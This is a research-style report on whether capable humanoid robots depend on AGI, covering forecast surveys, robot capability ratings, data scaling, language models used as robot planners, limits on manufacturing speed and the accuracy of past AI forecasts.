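The rapid scenario comes close to both AGI and capable humanoids, so the 14% is a forecast of the two together. Respondents who expected excellent office AI but clumsy robots in 2030 had no matching scenario. Under the instructions, which recognized that some abilities might advance faster than others, they had to choose the best overall fit. Respondents also had to predict which scenario an expert panel would pick most often, so the 14% is partly a forecast of other people's opinions.

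These scenarios can't show how much robots depend on AGI. The rapid-progress scenario includes good robots in its description, so the chance of good robots *given* rapid progress is close to 100% by definition, whatever a respondent thinks about the link between robots and AGI. Treating the 14% as a forecast for AGI and then adding a lag for robots would be circular.

The bundling also makes the economic results harder to interpret. For 2025 to 2029, the median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year overall and 3.3% under rapid progress. For 2045 to 2049, AI experts expected 3.0% overall and 5.3% under rapid progress. The extra growth could come from robots in factories, AI in offices, or both.

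The economists' figures also show why a large conditional effect can nearly disappear from an overall forecast. If we treat their medians as a single forecaster's averages, which is only roughly right, then growth of 3.3% under rapid progress, with a probability of 14%, and 2.5% overall implies growth of about 2.4% in the other 86% of cases. Rapid progress would add almost a full percentage point to growth if it happened, but the possibility of it adds only about 0.1 points to the overall forecast. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks AGI would transform robotics could still barely change the robot forecast because of it, if AGI is unlikely by the date in question.

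Karger and colleagues also asked about robots alone. Respondents estimated the chance that, by the end of 2030, an expert panel would agree that a household robot on sale could do at least four of five chores as well as a typical person, with more than 99% reliability. The chores were handling the dishes, doing the laundry, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming. But respondents answered this question only once, not separately for each scenario. Comparing their answers would show whether people who expect fast AI progress also expect good robots, but not what any one of them would expect of robots if AGI came late.

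A survey could find that out with three questions: the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, the chance of capable humanoids by then if AGI has arrived, and the chance if it hasn't. The answers would also show what people disagree about. With the invented numbers above, a forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance would give robots 50%, and one who gives AGI 30% would give robots 31%. Two others who both give AGI a 60% chance, but put *q* at zero and 40%, would give robots 34.5% and 50.5%. The gaps are similar, but evidence about AI research would help settle the first disagreement, while the second depends on how far robots can get without AGI.

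## Whether general intelligence is what robots lack

A robot loading a dishwasher can make a mistake of reasoning, such as putting the plates in the oven, or a mistake of movement, such as dropping them on the way to the rack. An AGI would presumably not put the plates in the oven, but it might still drop them if it were controlling a robot. More practice or a better hand might prevent the drops. If robots fail mostly at reasoning, they may well have to wait for something close to AGI, but if they fail mostly at movement, robot makers could succeed without it.

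### Epoch AI's ratings

*Where Autonomy Works*, a February report for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), is the broadest assessment of what robots can do. It covers 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. Rivière and Denain excluded robots that follow a script or a remote operator. For each task, they took the best remaining robot of any shape and looked for evidence of how often it succeeds, how fast it works, what it costs and whether it can handle new objects and places. They gave each task one of five ratings.

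| Rating | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown single skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Robots do most of it fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
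| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Taking a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Warehouse picking, underwater inspection |

In warehouses, Amazon's Vulcan arm handles books, bottles and bags of Skittles at close to human speed. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse systems succeed more than 99% of the time. The best furniture assembler the pair found could position one type of plank while a person did all the screwing. Physical Intelligence's robots fell between these extremes on the "Robot Olympics", a set of hard challenges such as unlocking a door with a key. They succeeded about 52% of the time on average. Their methods can probably do better, because the company had collected less than nine hours of data for most of the challenges.

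The ratings don't follow how much thought a task takes. Watering a plant requires more precision than inspecting a pipeline 300 metres underwater, though it sounds easier. An underwater vehicle can drift ten centimetres off course without doing harm, but a robot hand fails if it misses a glass by that much. Warehouse picking works partly because companies can arrange the warehouse around the robot.

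Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to do a learned task with new objects or in new places. A robot that can turn only one key in one lock is no use to someone with a different lock, and if the job never changes, a conventional machine usually does it better. Physical Intelligence's robot oriented its key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks.

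They consider speed a lesser problem. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but a robot that works 20 hours a day at a quarter of human speed does as much as a person does in five hours. At home, a robot can fold laundry slowly without anyone having to watch it.

Laundry and tidying got the highest household ratings because robots had done both in unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence's robots folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home, succeeding 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts and 75% of the time with harder clothes such as jeans. DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% were acceptable, but towels are all much alike. Robots could do parts of kitchen cleaning, such as loading large dishes, but not the whole job. Nobody had tested whether a robot that can load an empty dishwasher can also load a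 nearly full one.

The ratings are judgements, and many rest on companies' own demonstrations. They also don't show why robots fail to transfer skills to new settings. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen might fail to work out where the plates go, or it might work that out but fumble a cupboard handle it hasn't encountered before.

### Results since February

Robots have improved most visibly in endurance. In February, the best evidence for package sorting was an uncut one-hour video of a Figure humanoid that was about 95% accurate and roughly four times slower than a worker. In May, the company streamed its humanoids sorting packages around the clock. According to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, Figure reported 38,000 packages in 30 hours with no downtime, or about one every three seconds. That is impressive, but the robots did the same job throughout,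 so the run is almost no evidence of transfer.

Figure's September tests in 30 unfamiliar homes are more informative. Its robots succeeded about six times as often when they had learned from recordings of human behaviour. If nothing else differed, better data produced this gain without improving the robots' general reasoning.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 gives some support to both sides. Ai and colleagues describe the first signs of a robot recombining skills from different tasks to do something new, and The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company attributes this to the model's training rather than its design. But the robot could toast a bagel once a person talked it through the steps, so it evidently could make the movements but lacked the plan, which a better general model could supply.

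Overall success rates are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, Ticong (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index as finding that robots still fail about 88% of household tasks. The failure rate would be near 5% if the tasks were limited to folding towels and T-shirts, and near 100% if they were limited to cooking complete meals.

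### Whether skill grows predictably with data

If robots mainly lack experience, their success should rise steadily as they get more of it. Language models improved this way for years, following *scaling laws* that let developers predict how much better a model would get with more data, computing power and parameters. Robot makers would like a similar law so they could predict whether spending more money would get them a useful robot.

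Recent results from training robot models on human video are encouraging. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trained models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of first-person video of people, then adapted them to robots. Success rose in a "log-linear" way, with each doubling of the data adding about the same number of percentage points. *UniWAM* (2026) used up to 5,000 hours each of robot recordings and human video, and found a similar trend in how well a model predicted its training data. Success on real robots rose as these predictions improved. With little data, differences between human and robot bodies got in the way, but with more data the human video seemed to help.

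The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that in large experiments, new objects and surroundings often helped more than additional examples of the same situation. A robot trained once in each of a hundred kitchens would therefore usually cope better in a new kitchen than one trained a hundred times in the same kitchen. The basic Open-HumanWAM model succeeded 92% of the time in tidy simulated scenes but only 69% when the scenes varied at random. A version that had also learned from robot data before its final training scored 93% and 85%, so almost all of the improvement was in the varied scenes.

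Progress can be slow even if robots improve steadily with each doubling of data. Going from 100 to 50,000 hours takes about nine doublings, and a tenth would take another 50,000 hours for the same gain. High reliability could take much more data. To use an invented figure, suppose ten times as much data halves a robot's failure rate. Improving from 90% to 99% success would then take about 2,000 times as much data. A robot could therefore reach 90% quickly and stay there for years unless somebody found a more efficient way for it to learn.

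More robot training data is becoming available. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement recordings, over 11 times the largest robot dataset Ken Goldberg knew of in 2025. But *RoboJEPA* (2026) still calls scaling laws in robotics largely an open question because good data is scarce. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that coping with variety and moving precisely improve largely independently, so a robot could learn to recognize many kinds of locks and still be too imprecise to insert a key. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) says no one has a clear account of which problems more data will solve and which will need engineering on each robot.

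### Language models in charge of robots

A more direct test of whether robots lack intelligence is to put a highly intelligent model in charge of one. Many robots already use one AI model to plan the job and another to turn each step into movement. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, tested only the planning. It used a wheeled robot with a camera and no arms, so the AI only had to drive, turn, take photos and send messages.

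The robot's overall job was to deliver butter. It had to find some packages near the exit, recognize the one that needed refrigeration, notice when the customer had moved, wait until someone had taken the butter, and plan a long route in stages of at most four metres. Six models each tried six tasks five times. Three people did the same tasks by steering the robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

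The people succeeded 95% of the time on average, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time. No model detected that the customer had moved. Grok 4 announced its delivery and was back on its charger six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1 kept turning to get a better view of the packages until it output "I'm lost!" and gave up. The robot's body was so simple that these failures were mostly in planning and judgement. Five attempts per task are too few to rank the models, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance.

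Andon Labs doesn't seem to have repeated the test with 2026 models, so the old scores are probably out of date. Sharrock and colleagues also point out that Figure, which makes robots with arms, was using a planning model with only 7 billion parameters, although much more capable ones existed. They infer that movement, not planning, limited what robots could do in demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because Figure may have chosen a small model for its faster reactions.

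In July 2026, Berman and colleagues tested how well language models could do kitchen tasks by moving a simulated arm themselves. The best model succeeded 5.5% of the time. Reasoning for longer made little difference for most models. But on a smaller set of tasks, the best model's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a cursor on the camera image and read off the distance to that point. Apparently, it could already work out what to do but couldn't locate objects precisely enough. Claude, controlling a real robot dog, judged that a trash can was safely to one side, then walked into it and dragged it for a couple of metres, which could be a failure of reasoning or of vision.

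Two months later, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks (*An Unexpected Robot Policy*, 2026). Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had succeeded 0.9% of the time. Astra also beat all 40 publicly listed models built for robots, the best of which, DM0.5, averaged 19.3%.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% |
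| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra led the specialist most on the open tasks, followed by those that test generalization, and trailed it most on tasks that required precision. *Embo-Harness* (2026) found that Astra's success on another simulated benchmark fell from about 43% to 20% when it had to set the angle of every joint instead of choosing where the hand should go and leaving the joints to conventional software. So Astra's ability seems to come mainly from understanding the scene, and much less from knowledge of how robots move.

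Humanoids make this weakness worse because they have so many joints. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) reports that three leading models failed every task in its main test set. On 25 easier tasks, they succeeded less often with robots that could move in more ways, and none had a success rate above 20% with an arm on a mobile base. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Chinese humanoid maker Galbot found that Astra beat the comparison methods on 13 of 30 simulated humanoid tasks, but separate pretrained controllers moved the body. Thirty seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, so the simulator had to be paused for almost three hours in total.

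### Taking away the arm

To find out how many of Astra's failures were due to bad plans, the company StellarEdge AI removed the arm. In tests described in *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), Astra chose an object and a path, and the simulated object moved along that path by itself. The object still stopped when it hit something, and gravity still acted on it at the end. Astra succeeded in 76.2% of 210 attempts, compared with 22.5% when it controlled the arm in the standard way.

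The arm may not account for the whole difference of 54 points, because the version without an arm also had better tools for measuring the scene and ran at a higher reasoning setting. A fairer comparison is with Auriga, StellarEdge's own system, which gave Astra the same tools and an arm. Auriga estimates positions in three dimensions, lets the model preview a movement, and stops the arm when something goes wrong so that the model can try again. Auriga succeeded 59.2% of the time.

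| Out of 100 attempts | Number |
|---|---|
| Succeed with the standard controls | 22.5 |
| Also succeed with Auriga's tools and more reasoning | 36.7 |
| Also succeed if no arm is needed | 17.0 |
| Fail even without an arm | 23.8 |

The largest gain came from better software rather than a smarter model or a better arm. StellarEdge's developers got most of it by improving the software around the same model over 13 versions. The finished system also succeeded 73.2% of the time on a different set of simulated kitchen tasks, so they don't seem to have just tuned it to one benchmark. People wrote this software without AGI, though an AGI could presumably write it too.

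*LogLook* (2026) isolated planning in the opposite way, by keeping a robot's movement model the same and changing the planner. The robot succeeded in 59 episodes with a planner built on a leading AI model and in 62 with one that always received the correct next step from the benchmark. For those tasks, an AGI that only told the robot what to do next would have made almost no difference.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined individual movements across 12 benchmarks. Astra stated the purpose of each action, and a second copy judged whether the action achieved it. Grasping was the most common problem in most benchmarks. Three in five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, usually because it was slightly too high or too far to one side. Astra eventually corrected 58% of its failed actions, but only about a third of those in which it had misaligned an object.

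Only 0.2% of the failures involved acting on the wrong object or in the wrong order. This measure misses bad plans that are carried out as intended, because an action counted as a wrong choice only if it contradicted the purpose Astra had just stated. A robot that decided to put the plates in the oven and succeeded would have made no mistake by this measure. A quarter of the episodes with no failed actions still ended in failure. Some may have run out of time, and the judge makes errors, but the share is close to the 24% that failed without an arm. Bad decisions therefore probably account for a substantial minority of Astra's failures.

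### What would fix each failure

Sorting failures by their likely remedy gives a more useful picture than a single success rate.

| Observed failure | Likely remedy |
|---|---|
| Leaving before the customer has taken the butter | Better reasoning |
| Needing a person to explain how to toast a bagel | Better reasoning |
| Carrying on after dropping the object | Better reasoning or closer attention to the cameras |
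| Closing the gripper slightly off target | Better measuring tools or more physical data |
| Folding jeans less reliably than T-shirts | More physical data |
| Turning a key only in familiar locks | More varied physical data |
| Being unable to close a trash bag with one arm | Better hardware |
| Running out of battery after two hours | Better hardware |

Hardware probably deserves more rows than it has here. Most of the tests of language models were run in simulation, where motors don't overheat and fingers don't wear out. The one-armed robot is a real cleaning machine that can take a bag out of a building by lift. The best four-legged robots last two hours at most.

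Failures are easy to put in the wrong group, however. The roboticist who designed the Robot Olympics expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but he told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence had managed both with cameras and more demonstrations. The robots had needed more data rather than new hardware. Likewise, Astra's poor aim seemed to come from a lack of physical experience until StellarEdge gave it better ways to measure.

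An AGI that learned physical skills as efficiently as people do could fix many of the failures in the data group, as well as those in the reasoning group. This is a good reason to expect AGI to speed up progress in robotics, perhaps a lot. But it doesn't make AGI a prerequisite, since robots have been getting better at the same tasks through ordinary training.

Reasoning failures are also becoming less common without AGI. GPT-6 Astra does not meet the stricter definitions of AGI, but it plans well enough to succeed in three-quarters of RoboDojo attempts when it doesn't have to use an arm. Someone who thinks robots need AGI can fairly reply that these attempts are short, while a household robot would work for months and eventually face a burst pipe, a confused grandparent or a toy in the toaster. Nobody has tested a robot for long enough to know how often such events need something like human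 judgement.

### How to test whether robots need AGI

A person could stand in for AGI in an experiment. The same robot would do ordinary chores for a month in each of 50 unfamiliar homes. In some weeks the best available AI model would plan the work. In others, a person watching through the cameras would tell the robot what to do, but not how to move.

If the robot did little better with the person in charge, it would not lack the intelligence to plan. AGI could then help only in other ways, such as by learning movements faster or designing better hands. If success rose from 50% to 95%, planning would be the bottleneck, but that wouldn't show that robots need AGI. Models short of AGI might close the gap within a year or two, as they did on much of RoboDojo. The case that robots need AGI would be strong only if the gap persisted through several generations of better models and closed when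 one of them met a cognitive definition of AGI.

This experiment wouldn't test whether robots need AGI to learn movements efficiently. Better evidence would come from how their success rates change as companies add data. If several kinds of robot, with different hands, stopped improving well short of useful reliability despite ten times as much varied data, they would need something other than data. If people could do the same chores by operating those robots remotely, the hands would be good enough, and the robots would most likely need a better way to learn. If a robot did most household work unsupervised while its AI still couldn't do most office jobs, that would show that household robots don't need AGI.

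## How fast humanoid robots could be manufactured

Better software can reach every existing robot within days, but additional robots have to be built. So even after humanoids can do most manual work, it may take years to make enough of them to matter. In April 2026 Epoch AI published the most detailed public estimate of how fast output could grow if robots suddenly became that capable and demand was almost unlimited.

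### From thousands to millions

If output kept doubling every six months from the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. Epoch calls this highly speculative, because doubling from a few thousand is much easier than doubling from a million, and because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Epoch is more confident in the trend for four-legged robots, which customers use for inspection and security. Manufacturers made about 81,000 of them in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months.

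To estimate the effect of a sudden jump in demand, Epoch looked at wars.

| Product | Yearly growth before the shock | Yearly growth after it |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold |
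| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold |

In the cases Epoch considers most comparable, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, and no government is likely to do the same for humanoids. But robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more to investors than tanks were.

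The first delay is building factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Epoch expects a humanoid factory in China to take six to nine months if funding is unlimited. Western companies usually need more than two years to build a new factory, but they could convert a car plant in six to ten months.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and Epoch's basic humanoid needs six of them. That limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all the planetary reducers go into humanoids. A second type of reducer sets the same limit, because the world makes 2 million a year and each robot needs four.

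Epoch's basic humanoid doesn't have very dexterous hands. Tesla's latest Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Epoch thinks designs like this could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were the compact type used in wrists and fingers, current supply would be enough for only about 200,000 humanoids a year. Rodney Brooks thinks humanoids need better hands, but these would also make them harder to mass-produce, at least at first.

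Suppliers can expand, though. Making reducers requires precision to a few micrometres but no clean rooms, and Chinese companies are investing heavily. Epoch expects supply to at least quadruple by 2030 in ordinary conditions, and thinks it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

The study works through a scenario in which the jump in demand comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. That starting point looks realistic. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that the market researcher Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 64,000 a year, a rate that would have to double only about every ten months to reach 200,000 by the end of 2027.

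Applying the wartime growth rates for three years gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Epoch's estimate based on factories and parts is lower, because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. Under that estimate, 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, but more than 15 million would require unusual luck, particularly with reducers. The lower estimate is more convincing because it is based on specific constraints on production.

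### What the study leaves out

Epoch's estimates leave out help from AGI, which could speed up the expansion from the start, for example by designing robots that need fewer scarce gears or by coordinating thousands of suppliers. AI 2027 describes production reaching a million robots a month a year after superintelligence. Not all of these are humanoids, but the scenario clearly assumes that AI would save years.

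Robots that build robots would also raise output, but probably later. Epoch estimates that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need only 40,000 to 120,000 workers. China could easily find that many, so using robots in the assembly plants would cut costs but would not remove an important bottleneck. Robots would help more at companies that make parts and machine tools, and they would matter a great deal if output had to reach hundreds of millions.

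The assumption of unlimited demand, by contrast, may make Epoch's scenario too fast. A robot that did most chores but got stuck once a day and needed help would sell far more slowly than the scenario implies, and investors would be less willing to pay for 20 enormous factories. But if robots improved gradually, companies could anticipate demand and start building factories early, so more robots would be available when the software was ready.

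### Musk's billion robots

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, expects much faster growth. At a G20 meeting on September 1, 2026, he predicted that in ten years there would be "well over a billion humanoid robots", each about five times as productive as a person. International Business Times' *5 Wild Tech Predictions Elon Musk Says Will Reshape The World* reports that he called this a conservative estimate and based it on robots building more robots.

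Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids for the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 55,000. To build a billion more by the end of 2036, manufacturers would have to multiply their output by about 2.54 every year for ten years, even if no robot wore out.

That is slower than the current rate, since shipments have roughly tripled in a year, and slower than three of Epoch's six historical cases. But all three were American programmes in the Second World War, and none lasted close to ten years. Synthetic rubber grew fastest, and four years at its rate would multiply output by about 470, whereas Musk's forecast requires output to multiply by about 11,000.

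It also implies that companies would make about 600 million humanoids in 2036 alone. By Epoch's ratios, they would need around 1,200 factories on the scale of Tesla's in Texas, and 1,200 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Bank of America expects the parts for a Chinese humanoid to cost just under $17,000 by 2030, down from $35,000 in 2025. At that price, the parts for 600 million robots would cost about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of today's world economy. The parts would probably be cheaper by 2036, but someone would still have to finance the factories years in advance.

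For the next four years, Musk's forecast is not wildly different from other forecasts. Bank of America expects companies to ship 1.2 million humanoids in 2030. NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Market Could Reach $15 Billion By 2030* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts up to 446,000 from China alone. The market research firm IDC expects more than 510,000 worldwide, according to its *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

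| Forecast | Humanoids a year in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 446,000 |
| IDC | 510,000 |
| Bank of America | 1.2 million |
| Steady growth towards Musk's billion | 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, if demand jumps at the end of 2027 | 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible |

Bank of America's figures imply that shipments will grow about 1.9-fold a year from 2026 to 2030. If they kept growing at that rate until 2036, the world would have about 120 million humanoids, an eighth of Musk's minimum of a billion. Even if companies made 10 million in 2030, the top of Epoch's plausible range, they would have to nearly double output every year through 2036 to reach that minimum.

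Morgan Stanley also forecasts more than a billion humanoids, but by 2050, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s, according to Okdiario's *Elon Musk, CEO de Tesla (55 años)*. That date seems more reasonable, but the banks' forecasts for 2050 deserve little weight because even their forecasts for a single year can be far off. In January 2026, Morgan Stanley expected China to ship 14,000 humanoids that year. It has since raised the forecast to 28,000 and then to 50,000. Bank of America expected 90,000 worldwide, which would now require more than 50,000 to ship in the last quarter.

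Musk's forecast is physically possible, but it requires capable humanoids within a year or two, then a decade of growth unmatched by any of Epoch's cases. He also has a large financial interest in the forecast. He has said that Optimus will make up about 80% of Tesla's value (Rogelberg (2025), in *As EV sales continue to plummet*). In July 2026, Tesla was still installing its first Optimus production lines.

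### How many humanoids do paid work

Shipments are a poor guide to how much work robots do, and even the shipment counts differ. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 humanoids (Fortune (2026)), while IDC counted about 18,000 (CGTN (2026)). The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use. Its count leaves out consumer robots but includes robots without legs, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

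Estimates of how many robots do paid work differ even more. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. About 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, together roughly 4,000 robots. Another 19%, about 4,200, went to service jobs such as guiding visitors and working in shops. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data.

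TechNode (2026) gives a much higher share, with industrial and commercial uses accounting for more than 70% of about 19,100 shipments in the same six months, or over 13,000 robots. The categories probably explain much of the gap, because a robot rented to dance at a shopping centre counts as commercial use but isn't doing what most people mean by work.

Many of the humanoid robots in factories are being tested. *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* (Inside Logistics) cites an estimate by the research firm Interact Analysis that only about 10% of the 20,000 or more humanoids made in 2025, or about 2,000 robots, went into real-world use. Most of these deployments were small tests. *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited* (Wang, 2026) attributes them mainly to subsidies, strategic investments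 and supply-chain partnerships. The International Federation of Robotics says carmakers have only single- or double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants.

However, the number of robots at work is growing. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. Counterpoint attributes most of the third quarter's growth to service jobs like these. It says factory and warehouse projects are still proofs of concept, but expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

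A reasonable guess is that several thousand new humanoids went to factories and warehouses in 2026, and several thousand more to service jobs. Manufacturers could evidently supply more for such work, since most of the humanoids they already make go elsewhere. The main limit on paid work today is what the robots can do.

### How much of the lag is manufacturing

Manufacturing should add very little to the wait for the first capable humanoids. If existing bodies lack only the right software, companies could install it on robots they have already built and ship thousands more within months. If the robots need new hands or legs, the first few thousand might take up to a year longer, since a small production line doesn't need a huge factory. If these first robots arrive several years after AGI, research and testing would have to account for nearly all of the delay.

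Robots take much longer to become common in workplaces. One benchmark is the 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories (IFR, 2026). Another is 50 million humanoids, or one for every 40 workers if 2 billion people do physical work. The table starts from Epoch's scenario at the end of 2027 and assumes output grows smoothly until the end of 2030, then doubles every year.

| Yearly output at the end of 2030 | Years until 5 million built | Years until 50 million built |
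|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 million | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 million | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 10 million | 2.7 | 5.0 |

These times are slightly too short because output would grow slowly while companies built the first factories. Allowing for that, companies would need about three to five years after capable humanoids arrive to build as many as there are industrial robots now (about 5 million), and about five to eight years to build enough to make them common in ordinary workplaces (about 50 million). If capable humanoids arrived at the end of 2027, companies could reach both totals by the end of 2036. If they arrived at the end of 2032 and the build-up took as long, 5 million would still be possible by the end of 2036, but 50 million would not.

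If the breakthrough came later, the manufacturing lag would probably be shorter, because factories would have had more time to grow. If companies were already making 1.2 million humanoids a year, as Bank of America expects for 2030, and then doubled output every year, they could build 5 million in about two years. But they are unlikely to make that many unless humanoids are already fairly useful.

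Once robots are built, employers also need time to put them to work. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that AgiBot took about four months to get its first factory workstation running, but only one to two weeks for each copy. A robot that could learn a new job by itself would need even less preparation, though safety approval could still take time. The IFR doubts that humanoids will become universal helpers in factories or homes in the near or medium term (IFR). But if AGI solved the remaining research problems within a year or two, building enough robots would probably take longer than any other step in making them common at work.

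## How past forecasts of AI and robots have turned out

Many people who forecast AGI and humanoid robots made earlier forecasts that we can now check. A common reading of their record is that they have recently underestimated AI software and overestimated robots. If so, AGI is probably nearer, and the lag between AGI and robots probably longer, than most forecasters think. The evidence about AI forecasts is fairly good, at least for the past two years, but the evidence about robots comes mostly from executives' promises, which are a different kind of forecast.

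### AI forecasts since 2024

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. Developments they predicted in six months took between six and 18 months.

Todd also mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as a rise from 10% to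 20%.

The largest error was about mathematical research. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a large survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by December 2027.

AI had almost reached the expert panel's year-end forecast for time horizons before the survey closed. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median implies that the time horizon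 doubles about every seven months, but the AI Futures Project was already estimating 4 to 4.5 months. The experts may have been extrapolating an older, slower trend.

People who followed AI closely made more accurate forecasts. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI later compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

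| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
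| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, although OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, which helped late respondents. For example, o3 raised the top score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. The revenue forecast was much too low. Its starting figure was out of date, but even a forecast that revenue would triple from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would have reached only $19.2 billion.

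These respondents were not typical. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of the group expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Where they underestimated AI, their errors may look larger than they were because benchmarks favour work that is easy to check. A forecaster at Redwood Research had expected AI's time horizon, the length of task it can manage, to be about four times as long on tasks that were easy and cheap to check as on METR's usual ones. The real ratio was about 20, and possibly well over 100. But on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon was only a third to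 a half as long as on METR's. So the recent record is a good reason to expect faster progress in programming and mathematics than forecasters predict, but a weaker reason to expect it in office work generally.

### How close AI 2027 came

The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario is one of the few detailed forecasts that predicted faster progress than occurred. In August 2026, 16 months after publication, the project compared the scenario with reality on measures such as benchmark scores, computing power and revenue, and estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, AGI would arrive between October 2027 and June 2028 rather than in July 2027, a delay of 3 to 11 months that hardly matters for a ten-year forecast.

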